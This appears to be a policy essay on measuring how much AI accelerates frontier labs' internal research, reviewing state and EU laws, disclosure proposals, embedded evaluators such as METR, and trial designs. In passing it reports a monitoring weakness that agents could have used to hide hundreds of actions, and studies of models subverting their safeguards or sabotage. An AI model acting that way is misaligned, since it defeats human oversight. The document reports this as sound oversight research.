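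Even a complete summary could leave out the speedup. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example after a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Faster research is not such an incident, though a company that sees it as a route to such harm, as Anthropic does, would probably discuss it.

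Neither law defines how much use counts as "extensive". A company whose staff start using a model before its training ends, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6, has to decide for itself when that use becomes extensive. Companies also set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company doesn't have to make a new disclosure if it considers each change minor.

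A quarterly filing schedule can also miss the whole period between a model's internal release and its public announcement. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company files every 91 days, the chance that a filing falls due in a given six weeks is 42/91, so a regulator would have had about a 46% chance of hearing about Mythos Preview before the public did.

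New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that registration would start in November. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

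California protects whistleblowers only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who knows how fast the work is going but has no such duties would probably not qualify. The January paper finds no whistleblower protection in New York's law. Both states require companies to report safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those reports cover failures, so a laboratory that doubled its pace without a failure would not have to file one.

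### Audits in Illinois and a federal bill

California and New York have no way to verify what companies submit. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the companies send summaries without the underlying evaluation data. Summaries can leave out a lot. For example, readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report could not tell how close the company was to a doubling.

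Illinois' SB 315 could help because it provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor who saw staff surveys, compute records and the date staff started using each model could check or produce a speedup figure. The audit would add much less if it covered only whether a company follows its own safety policy.

An annual audit would also be slow. If the gain from AI doubles every five months, a year-old figure understates the current gain by a factor of more than 5 (2^(12/5)). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the first audits could come after the change they would need to measure.

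The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With the weights, officials could test an unreleased model and measure its lead over public ones. However, they would first have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody. A company that kept its best model in-house could ignore the request without risking that ban.

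### What the EU code of practice asks for

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A code of practice, published that July, sets out how companies that sign it will meet them. The code comes closer than the state laws to addressing research speedup. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and Pistillo quotes a measure under which the report must describe the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Another measure calls for a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

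A regulator with such a report on each unreleased model would know that the models existed and that staff used them for research, but neither measure requires developers to report how much faster the research went. Companies must file the report only for models they place on the market, so its value for measuring speedup depends on whether a model used only by its developer can count as on the market.

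### Whether the EU Act covers a model used only inside its developer

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with components such as tools and an interface. The Act applies to systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose models only when the company places them on the market. On a quick reading, a model that never leaves the laboratory is therefore exempt.

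The argument that the Act covers unreleased models starts from its definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A laboratory seems to do this when it gives its European staff an internal coding agent. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Almost any unreleased model that speeds up research is part of such a system, because a model needs tools, permissions and access to code before it can do research. Both Pistillo and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* find this argument plausible.

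Pistillo adds that if the Act excluded internal models, it would oddly cover a laboratory's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most capable general ones.

Opponents can point to the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before market release. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing on a model before the company markets it or puts it into service. Pistillo reads that exemption as ending when internal deployment begins, but it is hard to tell when that happens if staff test a model by using it for their ordinary work.

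Recital 97 may also contain the best argument against coverage. It states that the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that its current products work without the research its unreleased model is doing. A regulator could reply that this research produces the next product. Pistillo notes that a recital can help to interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. That weakens both the developer's argument and the argument for coverage, which relies on the same recital.

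Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act distinguishes this from product-oriented research, which it covers, but defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research includes scaling up production.

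By that analogy, a small model trained to study how neural networks work would be exempt, while a model that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not. A flagship model that the company also intends to sell would fail the "sole purpose" test. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and a general finding about training may end up in a product years later.

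Where a laboratory uses a model could matter as much as any of these definitions. A Californian laboratory could try to avoid the Act by keeping an unreleased model out of its European offices, but the Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. The Act might therefore still apply if the laboratory's European staff used research results that the model had produced in California. Pistillo regards the whole question as open, so for now outsiders can't rely on the Act to learn about an unreleased model.

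### What researchers have proposed

Companies must already give regulators some account of internal use, but the rules rarely specify what it should contain. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of questions for companies to answer about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models, including how long the models work without human steering and what share of internal inference runs on internally deployed models.

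They consider four items the most urgent:

- the behaviours that the company monitors and how it would respond to worrying ones
- how far internal models differ in capability from public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues also describe a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that companies update a report whenever a change invalidates their published argument that their internal use is safe. The length of the update would depend on how much the capability or risk had grown.

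*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* focuses on what should trigger a duty. Regulators could ask whether the company relies on a system's work, or whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, instead of accepting the company's "research" label. They could also cap the total inference compute a model can use before its first assessment. This is easier to verify but may track risk poorly. The January paper also suggests that companies submit the data and methods behind their summaries, and that penalties could include fines scaled to revenue and restrictions on releasing products.

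### Which proposals would supply the missing quantities

The release lag would be the simplest quantity to disclose. Charnock and colleagues ask for benchmark scores and a broad description of how internal models differ from public ones, which would show how far ahead the internal models are in capability. They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but ranked this lower. It should rank higher for measuring speedup, because the date staff started using a model gives the lag directly. A company worried about alerting rivals to a new model could wait until release to publish that date. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-4 when it disclosed that it had used the model internally for six months.

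A good measure of how much research AI does is harder to find. The human review rate proposed by Charnock and colleagues would show how well people supervise the models, but it could stay at 100% while AI went from writing a tenth of the changes to writing all of them. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts what researchers do on screen into categories such as designing experiments, debugging and reviewing AI output. The company would report the median and mean share of time spent on each category. Staff may object to the tracking, but a steady shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

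The proposed figure for inference compute would not separate unreleased models from public ones, because Charnock and colleagues count a public model as internally deployed if staff use it for research. A laboratory with no unreleased models could therefore report that 100% of its internal inference ran on internally deployed models. Because the figure is a percentage, it also would not show how much inference compute the laboratory used. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company divides its compute among research activities, and what share of its research spending goes on compute. They recommend that governments collect both measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

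Staff surveys are the only proposed disclosure in which researchers would directly estimate their speedup. Chan and colleagues propose asking them how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves and how their tasks have changed. Publishing the questions with the answers would address Redwood Research's complaint about Anthropic's survey. The answers would be more useful alongside the time records.

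Suppose staff spent half their time coding before AI and still do, and they say AI makes coding 4 times faster and everything else 1.2 times faster. A day's work now would have taken 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.6 days without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.6. A day's work from before AI would now take 0.5/4 + 0.5/1.2 = 0.54 days, so the uplift on old tasks is about 1.85. In Redwood's model, uplifts of 1.85 and 2.6 speed up the laboratory by factors of about 1.27 and 1.46. That range would probably be too high, since people tend to overstate their own gains, but it is far narrower than anything outsiders can calculate now.

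### Objections to disclosure, and the replies

Developers mainly object that the information is valuable to competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that compute figures could reveal a company's research strategy, and that naming a model's family could expose a large training run long before release. They suggest that companies publish only high-level or normalised figures and give the details to auditors under non-disclosure agreements. A company could, for instance, index its January 2026 research compute at 100 and report later months relative to that. Outsiders would see an acceleration without learning how many chips the company has.

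Delaying publication would also protect secrets without making the measurements much less useful. A laboratory's own figure, published three months late, would be no more out of date than most outside studies are when they appear, and it would cover the right people and models.

Another objection is that disclosure could make rivals go faster. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, others may feel pressure to follow. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's report with a related argument. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic already publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes how many hours its agents work. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak results. If they do, rivals may overestimate how far ahead the others are, and a standard figure from every company could correct that.

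Industry-wide figures would only partly hide individual companies' results because there are so few companies. If four laboratories had an average speedup of 1.4 and one of them knew its own was 1.9, it could work out that the other three averaged about 1.23. The public would not learn that one laboratory had nearly doubled its research speed.

Some security objections to disclosure barely apply to speedup figures. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it, but a survey result about speedup could not. Revealing that a company has a much stronger unreleased model is riskier, because thieves, including foreign governments, could learn what is worth stealing.

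Confidential reporting to a regulator reduces that danger, although transparency laws or a security breach could expose the regulator's files. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that other industries have managed confidential reporting. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

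A duty to disclose speedup could discourage companies from measuring it, and this may be the most important objection to such a duty. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about internal governance, where a company might avoid examining its practices closely if it had to publish the findings. Speedup is especially vulnerable to this problem because only the company can survey its staff, and a high figure can trigger burdensome precautions, as it does under Anthropic's threshold. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping reviews confidential, which would spare the company embarrassment but not the precautions. A rule that fixed the survey questions and the dates on which companies must ask them would address the problem more directly, since a company could no longer avoid a high figure by not asking.

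## Giving outside evaluators access to models, data and staff

A law can require a company to answer fixed questions, but the company still gathers the data itself. The alternative is to let outsiders do the measuring. Developers have voluntarily allowed this in several forms, which differ greatly in how much of a laboratory's speedup an outsider could see.

### From a two-week test to a long stay

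The lightest arrangement is to let evaluators test a model shortly before release. METR spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 this way in September. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR took no payment for the test. METR had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release the previous November (METR, 2025).

Outside evaluators who get a new model ten business days before its release see it two weeks earlier than the public. If unreleased models run about two months ahead of public ones, that removes only about a quarter of the lag. The evaluators also don't see any stronger model that staff already use but the company isn't about to sell.

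Reviewing a developer's own risk report gives an evaluator more evidence but less say over what to study. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it and samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers. The number of problems METR flagged fell from 23 in an earlier draft to 12 in the published review, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them.

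METR also saw an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4, which bears directly on research speedup. Effective compute is the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs. The estimate was redacted, which METR considered appropriate, and the public learned only that METR had seen it.

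The reviewer depends on the company's choice of what to include in the report. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on unpublished internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR itself set the questions for its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which no company could veto, though any of them could have withdrawn silently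 before giving that approval.

An evaluator that assesses several laboratories with the same process can estimate an average release lag. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which one was furthest ahead. The report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. If the average lag of two months held, public models had by then roughly caught up with the internal ones METR had tested.

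So far, only METR's eleven-week stay at Anthropic has produced an outside estimate of a laboratory's research speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The same work at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take a little over two person-years. METR could probably afford that, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but persuading the other companies to open their records may be harder.

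### The commitments of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, data and models. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Both described the evaluators' access as similar to an employee's.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says the companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. An auditor could carry out such an assessment by checking that a company protects and monitors its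 models as it claims, without asking how much faster its research is going.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. On 15 October it announced that METR had employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
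- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact their reports and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and far more access. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

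Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. With that access, METR could update its estimate of Anthropic's speedup every few months without negotiating for the data each time. Sam McCandlish said the eleven-week assessment was separate from the embedding programme, so a repeat isn't guaranteed. But METR has said its new funding will go partly to tracking recursive self-improvement.

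OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train. None of the four is assigned to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

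Many safety researchers said that the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

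OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work on its premises with access to its code, documentation and some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. Although they studied monitoring rather than speed, they found problems in three weeks that the company had missed.

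| Arrangement | Who gets in, and to what | Duration | Control of publication | What it can show about speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release (Opus 5.5) | METR; one model through an API | Ten business days | Anthropic could edit, METR approved the final text | Abilities of a model about to go on sale |
| Review of a risk report (Opus 4 and 4.1) | METR; drafts, internal evidence, interviews | Several drafts | METR wrote the review; Anthropic redacted its own report | Whether the company's argument holds up |
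| Tests at four companies | METR; best internal models and some non-public data | One month | METR wrote it; companies approved their own non-public facts | Release lag, without comparing companies |
| Long stay at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time METR staff; internal data, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | METR drew the conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | The whole laboratory's speedup |
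| Embedded at OpenAI | Four organisations; selected models, data and staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | OpenAI can redact | Very little, because the topics are alignment and monitoring |
| Embedded at Anthropic | Six METR staff; most internal systems | Since October 2026 | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | The same as the long stay, and how it changes over time |

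### What evaluators may say about redactions

In its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. METR applied this approach in its November assessment of Anthropic, which is why it could tell readers that evidence was missing.

After the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The Frontier Risk Report was a clear improvement because METR could mention redactions, but it did so only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A reader who saw no notice couldn't tell whether a company had removed nothing or only things that METR considered minor.

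A notice also says little about whether the company was right to remove something. METR's 2025 review applied four tests to Anthropic's redactions:

- what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- whether the reasons it gave in public were good ones
- whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of the missing material mattered to the reviewers' disagreements with the report.

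The last test is the most useful for a speedup estimate because readers can discount a number if the evidence behind it is missing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. She adds that this lets people judge the evaluators, since an opaque verdict from a careless or overly friendly evaluator looks much like one from a good evaluator. She also says companies would learn from each other's practices. Sharing is clearly good for safety methods, but sharing evidence about what caused a speedup could help rivals go faster.

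How much METR's new terms will help depends on what the redaction categories cover. UA.News reports that Anthropic may request redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If the list ends there, the company would have little basis for redacting a staff survey or a count of merged code. If it also covers anything that might help competitors, the public could see as little as it did in November.

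Evaluators also restrict themselves. In its policy on confidential information, METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on laboratories on the basis of non-public information, and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. These rules protect the trust on which METR's access depends. But when an outside study badly underestimates a laboratory's speedup, the independent experts best placed to know may be unable to say so.

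### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on its premises. A company could therefore avoid a critical evaluator without censoring one, and evaluators have to consider whether the company will let them in again. METR says its need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by the report's conclusions, but an evaluator under this pressure would tend to leave out weaker evidence of a fast speedup if the company found it awkward.

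METR and Transluce take no payment, though Transluce will use compute and devices that OpenAI provides. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

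METR accepts free tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for) from several companies. Some of this is unavoidable, because only the developer can run an unreleased model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens from the Anthropic assessment mostly to analyse data. But METR also uses company tokens for other research and engineering, so it would lose a benefit if a company stopped providing them. METR could use donors' money to pay for public models and accept free access only where no alternative exists.

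Ownership and jobs can also create conflicts of interest. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Companies also worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

Evaluators who have been given access still can't examine some topics. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The best safeguard in Transluce's agreement is its promise to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

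Two of OpenAI's terms would be especially damaging if they applied to a study of speedup. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will work with at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. Under that rule, a report on speedup would leave out the models that outside studies miss. The other term limits contact with staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to talk to but will talk only to those OpenAI authorises. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company that picks which employees describe their own speedup introduces a selection effect.

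### A randomised trial with the newest internal model

Even the eleven-week stay relied on records that Anthropic had kept for its own purposes and on what staff believed about their own speed. A randomised trial among a laboratory's own staff would close the gap more directly, by applying the method of METR's developer trials to the people and models that those trials could not reach. No laboratory has published such a trial.

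The most important comparison is between the newest internal model and the best public one. Researchers would list their upcoming tasks and estimate how long each would take. An embedded evaluator would then randomly assign one of the two models to each task, and reviewers who didn't know which model the researcher had used would judge the results. Tasks in both groups would use the laboratory's own scaffold and the same compute budget, so that any difference came from the model. If half the tasks in each group used a commercial scaffold instead, the trial would also show how much the internal tools add.

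METR's first trial gives an idea of the size needed. It put the slowdown between 2% and 39%, and the width of that interval implies a standard error of ln(1.39/1.02)/3.92, or about 0.079, in the logarithm of completion time. With 246 tasks in two equal groups, that corresponds to a spread between tasks (σ) of about 0.62. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model makes people r times faster than the other, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

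n = 15.7 × σ² / (ln r)²

tasks. The table assumes that a task takes two hours with the internal model, about the average length in METR's trial. The last column is the extra time that the control group needs because it has the weaker model.

| Internal model's advantage (r) | Tasks needed in total | Extra hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,324 | 132 |
| 1.2 | 362 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 74 | 37 |
| 1.8 | 36 | 29 |

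If uplift grows from 1.5 to 1.66 over a two-month release lag, r is about 1.1. METR measured an r of 1.8 in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, but those models were further apart. The lost work is small in every row, at most about three weeks of one person's time. The number of participants is a bigger burden, since the first row would need about 86 researchers if each completed about 15 tasks, as developers did in METR's trial.

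These figures are optimistic for research, where tasks vary more than bug fixes do. Doubling σ would quadruple the number of tasks the trial needs. The 36 tasks in the last row would also come from only two or three people, who couldn't represent a laboratory.

A control group with no AI would measure the total uplift, but the lab would lose much more work. OpenAI's staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep their agents for three months. By that estimate, taking agents away from a team of ten for three months would be like losing four people, or twelve person-months of work. Many staff would also refuse, as developers did in METR's follow-up trial.

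Refusal is a smaller threat when the control group gets the best public model, because researchers give up only a head start of a couple of months. They might still hold back the tasks where they expect the new model to help most. Evaluators could reduce this by drawing tasks from project plans that teams had already written, and could also publish a count of every refusal.

Some people in the control group would probably use the better internal model anyway. If the true advantage is 1.5 and a fifth of the control tasks are done with that model, the measured advantage falls to about 1.38 (1.5^0.8). Unlike refusal, evaluators can correct for this fairly easily, because the laboratory's logs record which model handled each task.

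The trial would still measure only the uplift to staff. In Redwood Research's model, an r of 1.1 would make the whole laboratory only about 4% faster than it would be with the public AI model. The trial also wouldn't capture research that agents do without anyone waiting for the results.

A company might object less to publishing this result than it did to METR's evidence in November, because competitors could learn nothing from a single ratio about how to train a better model. The ratio would reveal how strong an unreleased model is, but the evaluator could publish it when the model goes on sale. The company should agree to publication before the trial starts. If it could withdraw without public notice, as companies could in the spring, the public would be more likely to see low results than high ones.

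### Cheaper ways to measure the gap

A laboratory could get much of the same information by randomizing when its teams receive a new model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research. It could then let a randomly chosen half of its teams start, and let the other half start two weeks later. Nobody would lose a tool they already had, so there would be little reason to refuse. If the new model makes people 1.1 times faster, the laboratory would lose about half a working day per employee, averaged across both groups.

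Two weeks is short, however, and staff may not yet have learned to use the new model well, which would make its advantage look too small. Teams also share code, so those still waiting for the model would benefit from what the others produced. On the other hand, a company that finishes a model every month or two could repeat the experiment several times a year. If five new models in a row each made staff 1.15 times faster than the one before, staff would end up about twice as fast, though repeated errors in the same direction would compound too.

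Another option is to give an internal model to outside trial subjects. METR already has the methods and the developers. At the $50 to $150 an hour it has paid, a trial the size of the largest in the table would cost roughly $140,000 to $420,000. The trial would measure only the stronger model's contribution, because participants would lack the laboratory's codebase, documents and colleagues.

Developers would also worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models in March and had tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. Participants could work on the developer's premises and devices, as the evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot did, though probably fewer developers would agree to take part.

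A fixed survey at every laboratory would be the cheapest option and the easiest to repeat. The evaluator would choose a random sample of staff at each laboratory and ask them the same questions on the same dates. This could avoid the design faults that METR found in Anthropic's survey. Staff might still misjudge their own speed, but if those at two laboratories exaggerate by the same factor, the ratio between their answers is still right. The survey could then show which laboratory gains more.

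The survey becomes more useful if one laboratory also runs the trial. Suppose its staff say the new internal model makes them 1.8 times faster than the public one does, but the trial finds 1.2. They have overstated the speedup by a factor of 1.5. If staff at a second laboratory report 2.4, the same correction gives 1.6. This assumes that both staffs exaggerate equally. METR's own survey gives some reason to doubt that, since METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. A second trial at another laboratory would test the assumption.
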